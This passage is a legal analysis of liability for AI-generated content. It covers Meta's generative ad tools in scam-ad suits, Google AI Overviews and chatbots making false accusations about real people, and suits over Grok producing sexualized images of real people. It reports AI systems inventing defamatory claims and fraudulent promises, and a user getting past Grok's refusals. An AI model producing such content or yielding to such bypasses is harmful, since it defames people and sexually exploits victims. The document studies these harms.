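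### How courts came to ask about material contribution

The words "in part" in Section 230's definition of a content provider would cover almost any website if read broadly, since every site's forms, menus and layouts shape what people post. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, read them more narrowly in two cases.

In *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com* (2003), an unknown person made a fake dating profile of the actress Christianne Carafano, with her real address and suggestive answers to the site's questionnaire. She received obscene and threatening messages. The site had written the questions and the multiple-choice answers, but the court held that it had not provided the profile, because the user alone chose the answers.

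*Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) denied a website immunity for some of its content. The site required people looking for a room or a lodger to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, and filtered listings by their answers. The plaintiffs alleged that this broke housing-discrimination law. The court held that the site had helped develop the unlawful content by requiring the answers and building its search around them. The site was still immune for an open comments box, where users wrote whatever they liked.

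The court drew from this the test that Seeborg used. A service helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Offering "neutral tools" that a user then uses unlawfully is not enough. The court gave editing as an example. A site that corrects the spelling of a user's post keeps its immunity, but a site that cuts the word "not" from a statement that somebody did not steal an artwork is responsible for the libel.

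Seeborg's closest precedent was *Forrest v. Meta* (2024). Scammers had impersonated Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, in ads for a fake cryptocurrency investment. He alleged that Meta's software largely decided how the finished ads looked and automatically changed them to versions people were more likely to click. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* identifies the judge as P. Casey Pitts. Pitts found a factual dispute about Meta's role in the ads and refused to dismiss the suit.

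### Three advertising tools

The *Bouck* complaint named three tools in Meta's Ads Manager. The opinion, as extracted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads*, describes them as follows.

- Flexible Format picks which of the advertiser's images and other material to show, and chooses the layout and placement for each viewer.
- Dynamic Creative takes the advertiser's images, videos, text and buttons and combines them in new ways, so that different people see different versions.
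- Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to change the ad itself. It can write variations of the text, alter the background of an image, and add a button that leads to a WhatsApp group.

The investors alleged that the scammers had used these tools to produce at least 86 variations of the ads showing Subramanian.

The tools differ in how much they contribute to a fraud. Flexible Format mostly arranges what the advertiser supplied, as a newspaper's layout department would. Dynamic Creative can create a falsehood by combining material, for instance by placing one person's photograph beside another's quotation. But scammers who upload an expert's stolen photograph and an invented quotation have already supplied the lie. Only Advantage+ Creative adds words that nobody gave it. Seeborg noted that the court in *Forrest* had accepted less, because optimizing an ad's appearance was enough there. That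 part of *Forrest* is hard to reconcile with *Roommates.com*, because a layout that attracts more clicks makes a fraud more successful without making it more false.

### An ad about 10 percent a week

Seeborg illustrated his reasoning with an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who told Advantage+ Creative he wanted an ad asking whether people were "interested in making 10% weekly returns". At that rate, $1,000 would become about $142,000 in a year (1.1^52 ≈ 142), so the request itself was a warning sign. The tool produced several ads repeating the claim. It also wrote new ones, including one that asked readers whether they were tired of living paycheck to paycheck and invited them to "start earning steady weekly income with our proven system".

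The journalist supplied the 10 percent figure, and if the tool had only repeated it, Meta would have had a good argument under *Carafano* that the user provided the false claim. But the tool also described the income as steady and as the result of a proven system, which the request had not done. Both descriptions are factual promises to an investor, and both are false if no such system exists. Seeborg acknowledged that the software would not have produced the wording without the scammers' "inspiration", but concluded that "that language is still the creation of Meta".

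Meta answered that the advertiser chose from a menu of neutral options. Choosing a version makes the advertiser responsible for it, but Meta can also be a content provider for the same sentence.

The experiment is weak evidence about the China Liberal ads, because nobody had yet shown which words in them came from the tool. Seeborg was deciding only whether the complaint could proceed, and at that stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' factual claims as true. To win, the investors would have needed evidence that Meta's software had written some of the false statements and that those statements mattered.

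### Why Suddeth came out differently

According to Suddeth's complaint, the scammers created the ads entirely on their own and uploaded the finished material. His lawyers argued that Meta became a developer of the message by amplifying it, because its machine-learning systems chose who would see each ad and how often. Seeborg rejected this argument as "nothing more than an averment of facilitation".

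He relied on two Ninth Circuit decisions. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), a mother sued a website whose discussion groups had allegedly helped her son find the drugs that killed him. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), an underage boy had used a dating app and met men who assaulted him. The court held that the features connecting people on both services were not content, because they worked on whatever users wrote.

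The two March rulings differ because the plaintiffs alleged different things, though the scammers may have made the ads in the same way. The Pheton scammers also bought their ads through Ads Manager. Suddeth could not see how the ads were assembled, and his complaint fairly noted that the full extent of Meta's role was in the company's "exclusive possession". But proof that Meta's software had reworded the text might not have helped him much, because his main grievance was the theft of his name and face, which the scammers supplied. The *Bouck* investors complained of false promises, which software can add to.

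Seeborg also rejected Suddeth's attempts to avoid Section 230 by relabeling the claims. The Ninth Circuit limits the exception for intellectual property to established federal rights such as patents, copyrights and trademarks, so the exception does not cover state-law claims over the use of someone's likeness or this false endorsement claim under the federal Lanham Act. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighboring states, reads the exception to include state publicity rights. Seeborg also rejected the argument that Meta should have warned users about scams, because Suddeth had not alleged that Meta learned of a conspiracy other than through its role as publisher.

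Seeborg let the advisers amend their complaint. They dropped their claims about the ads and now say that the impersonation happened only inside WhatsApp groups, according to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026). WhatsApp is the Meta product in these suits most like Anderson's telephone company, because it encrypts messages so that only the people in the chat can read them. At a hearing in August, Seeborg called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling" (Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*).

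### Can a company know what only its software has read?

Even after getting past Section 230, the *Bouck* investors had to show that Meta had aided and abetted a fraud to hold it liable, which in California requires actual knowledge of the particular wrong. Seeborg accepted that a general awareness of scams on Meta's platforms would not be enough, and that a company does not usually learn of a fraud just because the transaction passes through routine checks.

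He made an exception here because the ads were "facially ridiculous". In them, a Bank of America strategist apparently promoted something called "AI Investment" and offered, for free, daily returns several times what the stock market earns in an average year. If ads like that had passed Meta's review, a jury could infer that Meta knew they were fraudulent.

Meta replied that its review relied heavily on automated systems, which can miss violations. Seeborg found this "confounding". He wrote that Meta had decided to use software for the first check and could not then "claim it had no idea what was going on". He added that Meta might have known even earlier, when a scammer asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous profits.

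This partly answers a question left over from *Primrose*, where Western Union escaped liability for a large loss in part because its operators could not understand the coded message. Information that only software has received can count as the company's knowledge, at least when its meaning is obvious and the question is whether a complaint can proceed. That departs from Justice Bracken's reasoning in *Lunney*, where it mattered that no Prodigy employee had approved the messages.

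*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that Seeborg never addressed when a machine "knows" something. If he meant that Meta had been willfully blind, he needed to explain why automating a review counts as willful blindness when so many companies do it. A filter might score an ad for nudity and banned words without analyzing its financial claims at all. Calling that knowledge would attribute to the company a judgment that no person or program had made.

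Another criticism, in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, on Tushnet's blog, is that the ruling penalizes a company for reviewing ads by machine when it could have reviewed nothing. This is close to the incentive that alarmed Congress after *Stratton Oakmont*. The post adds that the plaintiffs may struggle to show that they reasonably relied on ads so absurd that Meta must have seen through them.

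The best reply is that a company could otherwise avoid knowledge by replacing its clerks with programs. In *Paton*, a clerk who read a telegram gave the telegraph company knowledge of its contents, and it would be odd if a program with a much better grasp of language did not do the same for its owner. That reply depends on what the program can do. A language model that has just written an ad promising steady weekly income has in some sense processed the ad's meaning, while a keyword filter has not. A court could find out what the system detected and what the company had designed it to look for, since both are questions of fact.

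Seeborg's reasoning about prompts would also apply to chatbots, because the model has to process every request before it can answer. That reasoning would rarely matter in a libel case, though. A promise of 40 percent a day is implausible to anyone who reads it, but a claim that a cashier steals from the till may well be true, so the company could not tell from the request alone that the accusation is false.

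### The June dismissal

The allegation that Meta's software helped write the false ads defeated Meta's Section 230 defense in March, but it also led to the dismissal of the *Bouck* suit on June 11. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 bars large class actions under state law that allege false statements in connection with buying or selling nationally traded securities. Congress passed it to stop investors from avoiding the stricter federal rules for securities fraud by suing under state law. Meta argued that if its software had helped write the ads, the suit was about Meta's own false statements to people who then bought shares.

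Seeborg agreed. The investors had argued that Meta's statements only steered them into the WhatsApp groups and were not material to their decision to buy. He thought they were trying to have it both ways. If the statements were material, the 1998 act barred the claims, and if they were not, the claims failed anyway.

In July another judge of the same court dismissed two similar suits for the same reason. The suits involved nearly $30 million in losses, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. Investors could in theory sue under federal securities law, but they would probably fail because those claims are hard to plead, according to Eric Goldman's blog.

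The plaintiffs in *Bouck* therefore lost, as the housing groups eventually did in *Roommates.com*. Those groups defeated the site's immunity in 2008, but in 2012 the Ninth Circuit held that the housing law did not cover a person's choice of roommate. The June ruling in *Bouck* did not withdraw what Seeborg had written about Section 230, and the 1998 act would not affect a claim by someone a chatbot had defamed. But the March ruling is one trial judge's view of an unproven complaint, and no other court has to follow it.

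### Is a tool neutral if it treats every user alike?

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, argue that Seeborg's distinction between the two suits does not hold. An algorithm that targets ads is neutral because it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers. A generative tool also depends on what the user asks for and works the same way whatever the user's purpose, so by the same logic it should be neutral. "Proven system" might be accurate in an ad for a fitness program, and the software cannot detect that this advertiser has no system.

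Treating every user alike was not enough for immunity in *Roommates.com*, where the site put the same questions to every subscriber. In the Ninth Circuit's cases, a tool was neutral because the user supplied the unlawful part. A generative tool can meet that standard when it fixes grammar or repeats the advertiser's own claim, but the same tool can fail it when it adds a promise. The argument that the software could not detect that the promise was false also counts against Meta, because the tool had no basis for writing that the system was proven.

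Baran and colleagues have a stronger point about the word "creation". Seeborg could have held only that Meta may have contributed materially to the ads, and they say no court in the Ninth Circuit had previously let a claim proceed on the theory that a platform itself creates ads written by its tools. The difference doesn't matter for Section 230, since partial responsibility is enough to lose protection, but it can matter for liability. A company that merely assists a fraud is usually liable only if it knew about it, while some claims against the maker of a statement, such as false advertising under the Lanham Act, do not require intent. A later court that used Seeborg's phrase to decide liability would be going much further than he did.

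Three years earlier, the lawyer Jess Miers had made a broader case for protecting generative AI in *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT and Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). A chatbot writes nothing until a user prompts it, and its answers draw on text that other people wrote. On this view, the user and the writers of the training text provide the information, and the service only processes it, as a search engine does when it automatically assembles a snippet from a web page. Courts have protected search engines from liability for such snippets.

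A ghostwriter also writes nothing until a client asks, but the client is not the book's only author. The snippet comparison fits a chatbot that quotes someone else's page, but not one that invents a sentence, since no training text contained the claim that this particular scammer's system was proven. Miers's position is most persuasive where the user dictates the unlawful part, as the Reuters journalist did with the 10 percent. A company that lost protection even in those cases would have a strong reason to refuse any request that mentions money or a named person.

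Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) argued in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that whether Section 230 protects generative AI depends on the technical details of how a system produces its text, and that generative AI should not have blanket immunity. A system that retrieves a passage and reproduces it word for word has a much better claim to protection than one that writes freely, and many products do both.

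Meta's tools support their view, since a layout picker, a mixer and a text generator all appear on the same screen. A provider can also change its legal position by changing its tool's design. An advertising tool might only shorten or rearrange the advertiser's own claims, and leave a blank where the ad needs a fact the advertiser didn't supply. Such a tool would be duller than Advantage+ Creative, but its owner could reasonably argue that every promise in the ad came from the advertiser.

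Eric Goldman's blog suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 doesn't protect anything new a model writes. That is a useful warning to companies, but it goes further than the test. A model that adds a cheerful greeting or a blue background to a fraudulent ad has created something new without contributing to what makes the ad unlawful.

### A defense that a company may have to prove at trial

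If protection depends on which words came from the software, a court may need evidence before it can rule. A service that loses its first motion to dismiss would like to appeal before paying to collect that evidence, but the Ninth Circuit held on August 10, 2026, that services have no automatic right to do so.

The case, reported as *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (9th Cir. 2026), grew out of thousands of suits alleging that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behavior and fail to protect children. The trial judge had ruled that Section 230 blocked some of the claims but not others. A party can normally appeal only after the whole case has ended, but Meta relied on a narrow exception for rulings that permanently settle an important issue separate from the merits and would be pointless to review later.

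Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for a unanimous panel, held that Section 230 gives a company a defense to liability rather than an immunity from suit. An immunity from suit is a right not to face a trial at all, so an appeal after trial would come too late to protect it. An appeals court can still enforce a defense to liability after a verdict, so later review would not be pointless.

Meta's best textual argument relied on a sentence in Section 230 providing that "no cause of action may be brought" and no liability may be imposed under inconsistent state law. If the second half covers liability, the first half should mean something more. Nguyen answered that "cause of action" might refer to suits for an injunction, or that Congress might have repeated itself to be safe. She contrasted the wording with a law on emergency medical products, which makes companies "immune from suit and liability".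 The Tenth Circuit had also concluded, in 2016, that Section 230 gives immunity from liability but not from suit. Nguyen also found that the trial judge had not made a final decision on the defense, and that applying it meant examining the substance of each claim.

Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, called the decision misguided and warned on behalf of EFF that both small and large services would find it harder to end suits early. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), Mike Masnick argued that courts had already been weakening the law for several years. The burden they fear is real, but trial judges can still dismiss weak cases, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth* without a hearing. They can also allow an early appeal, though Meta sought permission for one group of the claims and did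 not get it.

The ruling is likely to matter more for AI companies than for services that only host posts. A company has to establish its Section 230 defense, and a plaintiff can defeat an early motion by alleging facts that put the defense in dispute. Alleging that a model added the unlawful statement will often be enough. The user's request, the model's answer and any later edits would settle the matter, and the company usually holds those records. They could support a motion to end the case before trial if the statement was already in the request, but they would help the plaintiff if it first appeared in the answer.

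## Google's AI Overviews and false statements about real people

In *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg had to ask which words in an ad came from the scammers and which came from Meta's software. The same question arises for Google's AI Overviews, though their source material comes from websites instead of the user. A language model writes the overview from pages that Google's search finds, and Google shows it above the ordinary results with links to some of those pages. When the overview repeats an accusation from a linked page, Google can claim to be passing it on. In January 2026, however, Google showed users accusations against two Munich publishers that none of the linked pages contained.

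### Two publishers and somebody else's scam

The publishers are a parent company and its subsidiary, GeraMond. The parent has twelve imprints and sells their books and magazines through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview on January 20 began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay. A search six days later produced a different text, about bills for "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls that customers could not remember.

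Both overviews tied the shop to other companies. The publishers' side denied any connection with those companies in a sworn statement to the regional court (*Landgericht*, or LG). The court noted in its judgment, LG München I (2026), that the first source listed was a law firm's warning that did not concern the publishers.

Their lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that e-mail address and referred them to an online form. They filled in the form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. Meanwhile, a search on February 10 produced much the same accusations. Later overviews told users not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

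On May 28 the court granted an interim injunction that barred Google from repeating eight claims about the parent company and seven about the subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The publishers had not asked for damages in this proceeding.

The court refused to forbid two claims. The first was that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector. The court held that this claim was not damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. The second was that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court said that neither overview contained this claim, which is puzzling because the first overview, as the judgment reproduces it, ends by warning of such a scheme.

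### Why the court treated the overview as Google's own statement

In Germany, people whose rights have been violated can demand an injunction without proving fault. But the law distinguishes between someone who directly causes a violation and someone who only contributes to another person's violation. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled in 2018 that a search engine normally only contributes, and has to act only after a specific complaint about a violation that is obvious at first glance. Google argued that this lighter duty applied to it and that the publishers' complaint showed no obvious violation, since Google could not know whether the publishers had dealings with the other companies.

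The Munich court held Google directly responsible. The overview answered the search with "Yes", arranged the material under new headings and gave advice, none of which appeared in that form on the linked pages. Google had introduced the software, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court relied most on the fact that no linked page connected the publishers with the other companies, so this accusation originated with Google. An American court would probably find that Google had contributed materially to what made the text unlawful.

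The court also applied its reasoning to claims that may have had a source. Google pointed to customer reviews complaining of undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The court said Google had made such claims its own by rewording them and, because they were damaging, had to show they were true. Reviews by unknown users did not prove that. This part of the ruling is harder to defend, because a faithful paraphrase adds nothing to the reviewer's accusation. It matches the old rule that repeating a libel counts as publishing it, but in the United States, Google could argue under Section 230 that the reviewer had provided the information.

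Under German law, some of the overview's claims, such as the one about dubious practices, counted as opinions, which normally enjoy strong protection. The court gave the claim about dubious practices less protection because an algorithm had produced it and nobody at Google held that view. Google therefore has to answer for the opinion as its own without getting the full protection of someone who holds it. The court also reasoned, more convincingly, that the opinion rested on a connection with other companies that the court had to treat as false.

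In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The theory is unusual mainly because it abandons a protection that German courts had given search engines for years. The court spent much of its judgment explaining why it abandoned that protection.

### What ordinary search results have that overviews lack

The Federal Court of Justice had protected search engines because they cannot realistically check the pages they list. They have no contact with the authors, and a general duty to investigate would threaten a service without which people could hardly use the internet. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to overviews, because Google can compare its own summary with the pages behind it without contacting anybody, and people can already find their way around the internet using the list of links. Google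 argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but offered no evidence for this.

Google also relied on a 2013 ruling in which the Federal Court of Justice treated autocomplete suggestions as Google's own content but held Google responsible only once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich court replied that an overview differs from autocomplete because it gives an answer rather than suggesting a question.

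The court also considered what would happen to victims if Google had only a search engine's duties. The publishers could not sue the people who wrote the linked pages, because those people had never made the accusation. If Google also had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to remove a false claim that took some work to disprove. Whether the victim could sue someone else also mattered in *Anderson*, where one of Justice Witmer's reasons for protecting the telephone company was that the bishop could sue Donald Jackson. When the software invents the accusation, the victim has no such speaker to sue.

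The judges thought it might be reasonable to require Google to check its text only after a complaint, which would put it in much the same position as an American bookshop. But Google had received complaints and had not compared its text with the sources. The court also denied Google the Digital Services Act's protection for hosts, because it was doing more than storing other people's information. The injunction was still necessary after Google changed the overview, because the software might produce the same claims again and Google had not made a promise, backed by a penalty, to prevent it.

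### The argument that users can check the links

Google argued that sensible users know they cannot trust AI blindly and can open the links to check the summary. The court accepted that users could do this, but held that a speaker is normally liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines and website teasers, because many people read no further. The overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so most readers would have had no reason to check it.

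The judges added that an overview would be of little use if readers had to open every link before relying on it. Google can hardly promote the feature as a way to save time and also expect readers to check every source themselves. Google's argument would have been stronger if the overviews had carried a prominent warning, though a warning would not have helped the publishers much if readers believed the accusation anyway.

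### The Berlin ruling on perfume imitations

Four days later, a Berlin court came close to taking the opposite view. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume distributor objected when Google's overviews and its conversational AI Mode named cheap imitations of famous scents. The court thought a reasonably attentive user would see the overviews as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to write its own content. It also thought Google had no decisive influence over an answer, because the answer depended entirely on which pages by other people matched the search.

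The Berlin court had to decide whether Google had used the perfume trademarks in its own commercial communication, a requirement of trademark law, while the Munich court considered damage to a company's reputation. The websites summarized in the Berlin case did compare the imitations with the branded perfumes, so a later court could treat a faithful summary as a search result and an invented accusation as Google's own statement. The Berlin ruling also gives little guidance on complaints, because the distributor had expressly not argued that Google ignored one.

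The two courts disagree, however, on control. The Munich judges have the better argument where the summary contradicts or goes beyond its sources, because the people who wrote those pages cannot have controlled a claim that none of them made. The Berlin reasoning is more persuasive for a summary that sticks to its sources.

By June 12, Google had said it would appeal the Munich judgment, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). In a statement to The Decoder, Google said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and not about how overviews work in general (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*). The Decoder expects Google to cite the Berlin ruling.

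### Walters v. OpenAI: a false statement without liability

American libel law makes fault much more important, so a company can be the author of a false accusation and still win. Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI in 2023. According to Covington's *Georgia court dismisses defamation suit against AI developer OpenAI* (2025), a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint in a lawsuit that had nothing to do with Walters. ChatGPT described it as a complaint against Walters for fraud and embezzlement. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) described the case as apparently the first libel case over a chatbot's output.

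Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, without a trial. She held first that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken ChatGPT's summary as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) attributes the result to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT sometimes gives inaccurate information, and to the journalist's admission that he had not believed the summary.

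OpenAI also won on fault and damages, according to Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented it. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI knew the journalist would receive a false answer or recklessly disregarded the risk. The judge did not find negligence either, because OpenAI had led the industry in reducing invented answers and had warned users that they still occurred. Walters also could not recover damages on these facts. A newspaper could raise the same three defenses, so OpenAI did not need to count as a conduit to win.

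The first ground depends heavily on who read the answer. An employer searching for a job applicant's name may be a less careful reader than a journalist who doubts an answer while working on a story. The finding on negligence could also come out differently for a search summary, because Google's software already has the pages it is summarizing, while OpenAI could not have checked ChatGPT's answer against every document a user might mention. If an inexpensive automatic comparison would have caught the false claim, a private person such as the cashier could argue that Google was careless not to run one.

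### Starbuck v. Google: what a warning to the company changes

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, says he warned Google repeatedly. In December 2023 he complained publicly that Bard, a chatbot that Google later merged into Gemini, had tied him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him for two months, then wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck's letters reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. His lawsuit concerns 22 answers that he dates between August 14 and October 17, including false claims that he had shot a man and that several women had accused him of sexual assault. Google has not argued that any of them is true.

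Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the suit, saying that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone they misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*). Google argued in its motion that he had not properly alleged publication to third parties, actual malice (knowledge that a statement was false, or reckless disregard of whether it was) or damages. It did not claim immunity in the motion, either as a carrier or under Section 230, and for the purposes of the motion it assumed that an AI system's answer could be defamatory.

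The court denied the motion on July 24, 2026. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) explained that a Delaware plaintiff at this stage needs to show only that success is possible, not probable. Google relied on *Walters*, but Cason decided that case after both sides had gathered evidence, and Walters never rebutted the expert testimony about the warnings. In *Starbuck*, nobody had yet shown what warnings Google's users saw. Delaware law also does not require a plaintiff to prove that the reader believed the accusation, so the journalist's disbelief in *Walters* would not have decided the case in Delaware.

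Some of Starbuck's allegations are weak because they rely on the output of Google's own AI. According to one output, the AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. According to another, it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. A chatbot ordinarily has no access to its conversations with other users or to its designers' intentions, so both outputs may be as invented as the accusations. Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a system he described as constantly wrong. Without evidence, Adams would not rule out that the two outputs were true.

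The letters are better evidence of actual malice. A public figure must show that a person at the company who was responsible for the publication had that state of mind. Software has no such state of mind, but an employee who reads a detailed complaint and could stop the answers does. Starbuck still has to prove that the letters identified these particular statements, that the right people saw the letters, and that those people could have done something. The letters went to Google's lawyers, and Google argued that lawyers do not run its AI systems. Adams declined to decide, before any evidence, that the legal department had no part in policing those systems.

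Google could still win. Starbuck says two people asked him about accusations they had seen, and his lawyer conceded that they would eventually have to be identified and questioned. If only Starbuck and people working for him obtained the answers, he will struggle to show that Google published them to anyone else. He would also have to prove malice by clear and convincing evidence. He does not have to prove lost income for now, because the court found his claims of fear and distress sufficient under both Tennessee and Delaware law.

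### Volokh's argument about complaints

Eugene Volokh, a law professor who wrote *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output*, thinks existing libel law can reach AI companies. In a 2025 Reason post on the Starbuck suit, he suggested that a company that keeps publishing a false statement after its executives and lawyers learn of it may be acting with actual malice. On this view, the relevant knowledge is the company's, so a court need not decide whether a machine can know or intend anything, the problem raised in *Bouck*.

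Volokh's approach makes liability depend on a complaint, which is fair to companies that cannot predict every false answer. But complying with a complaint is harder for an AI provider than for a bookshop, which can take one book off the shelf. A model may word the same accusation in countless ways, and the publishers in Munich found a reworded version six days after the first. The simplest response is to stop the model from answering any question about the person who complained. This would also block true and useful answers, including those about other people with the same name, and it would give people who want to hide true information a reason to complain.

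The cost of lawsuits adds to that pressure. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer discuss why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content and whether suits like Starbuck's could change AI development or lead to a wave of expensive litigation. The risk of expensive litigation is real under Delaware's permissive rule, because a plaintiff can reach the costly evidence-gathering stage with allegations that may later fail. A narrower duty would reduce that risk. A company could be required to stop a specific false claim and close variations of it once it has a complaint with supporting evidence, without having to guarantee that the model will never make another mistake about that person.

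### Schneier and Sanders on hired writers

In a June 2026 essay, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders concluded from the Munich ruling that Google should not escape liability for inaccurate summaries by using AI to write them. They argued, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Google would be liable if it paid people to write the summaries. They contrasted AI summaries with telephone service, because a telephone company neither knows nor answers for what its customers say. If using AI removed liability, they argued, companies would have an incentive to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with software, both to save money and to avoid responsibility for mistakes.

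The decision in *Anderson* depended less on the telephone company's ignorance than on the fact that it did not help compose the message. Google's software composes the summaries, so the correction does not undermine the essay's conclusion.

American law already treats false statements by software more leniently than those by employees. If a magazine writer invented an embezzlement charge, the writer would know it was false, and the magazine would normally be liable. When a model invents the same charge, possibly nobody at the company knows about it. Walters lost partly for this reason. Holding AI companies liable as if a person had written every answer would remove this leniency, but it would require courts to treat an ordinary software error like a deliberate lie. Negligence is a more sensible standard for people who are not public figures, because it depends on what checks the company could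 reasonably have made.

### Are there 16,000 wrong summaries a second?

*If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that the Munich ruling "could be devastating" for AI Overviews, because Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year and tests found mistakes in about 10 percent of overviews. It estimates that this produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second. The arithmetic is right if every search produces an overview, since 5 trillion searches a year is roughly 159,000 a second. If only one search in four produced an overview, the figure would be about 4,000.

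The 10 percent figure is uncertain too. Fast Company Middle East's *Publishers can’t control AI answers. They can’t ignore them either* reports that the *New York Times* commissioned a study from the AI startup Oumi in spring 2026, and the figure probably comes from that study. The error rate on test questions may differ from the rate on real searches. Most of the errors are also harmless, as Schneier on Security acknowledges.

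At 4,000 errors a second, Google would show about 346 million wrong summaries a day. Even if only one in a million of them defamed somebody, that would be about 346 defamatory summaries a day, although several might repeat the same accusation against the same person.

The Munich ruling forbids particular claims about two companies that went to court. It does not make Google pay for every false statement, and the judges were open to a duty that begins only when someone complains. Under that rule, Google's costs would depend mostly on how many people complain and how cheaply it can check their complaints against the linked pages. In the publishers' case, checking would have meant reading a law firm's article and noticing that it was about someone else.

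## Grok's edited photographs: did the user or the company make them?

No website had accused the Munich publishers of the scheme that Google described, so Google had nobody else to blame. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, can blame the users of its chatbot Grok, who gave it photographs of real people and asked for sexualized versions, which Grok produced. On the facts, this is the best case yet for blaming the user, who chose the victim, supplied the picture and asked for what made the result unlawful.

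In December 2024, Grok became part of the social network X, which xAI also owns. At first only paying subscribers could ask it to edit an image in a post, and it published the result as a public reply, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). A year later X opened image generation to all its users. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok then made about 3 million sexualized images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. xAI restricted the feature on January 8, 2026.

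### xAI sues a user

In July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man who already faced criminal charges of sexually exploiting minors. It was apparently the first suit by an AI company against a user over its system's output, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). xAI alleges that Harwood broke its terms of service, which forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons", and that he bypassed Grok's safeguards after Grok refused his requests. The company wants damages and an order permanently barring him from the service.

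Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) adds that xAI relies on an indemnity clause, which requires users to cover losses they cause the company. Harwood would then have to pay for any suits that his victims bring against xAI. Such a clause does not stop victims from suing the company, though, and few users could cover the losses. The rocket company SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from the Grok suits and other claims, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

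The terms may not bind every user. In August, a California judge in a separate privacy suit found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give people reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. That ruling concerned a clause on where users may sue, but a user who signed up through the same screens could raise the same objection to the indemnity.

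### Victims sue xAI

Four people are suing xAI in a proposed class action in San José. One of them, a South Carolina woman, posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X on January 2, 2026, and found the next day that Grok had altered it and published the result. The case is before Judge P. Casey Pitts, who refused to dismiss *Forrest v. Meta*.

xAI's arguments to Pitts in September were about procedure. It asked him to move the case to Texas, because X's terms send users' lawsuits there, and to pause it while related criminal cases went ahead. He refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The terms have an obvious limit here. One of the four plaintiffs alleges that her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a child, and xAI does not appear to claim that she was ever an X user. She has no more connection to its contract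 than a person libeled by a garbled telegram had to Western Union's printed form.

Five children have brought another proposed class action in California, and two Arkansas families sued in July. In London, the Labour MP Jess Asato sued xAI in June over fake sexualized images of her. xAI has sued Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, in Texas, arguing that she broke its terms by suing the company in New York (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*).

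No ruling in these cases has yet decided whether Section 230 protects xAI. The California rulings concern where the suit should be heard, whether it should be paused, and whether the plaintiffs may stay anonymous. English law has no equivalent of Section 230, so Asato's case will not settle the question.

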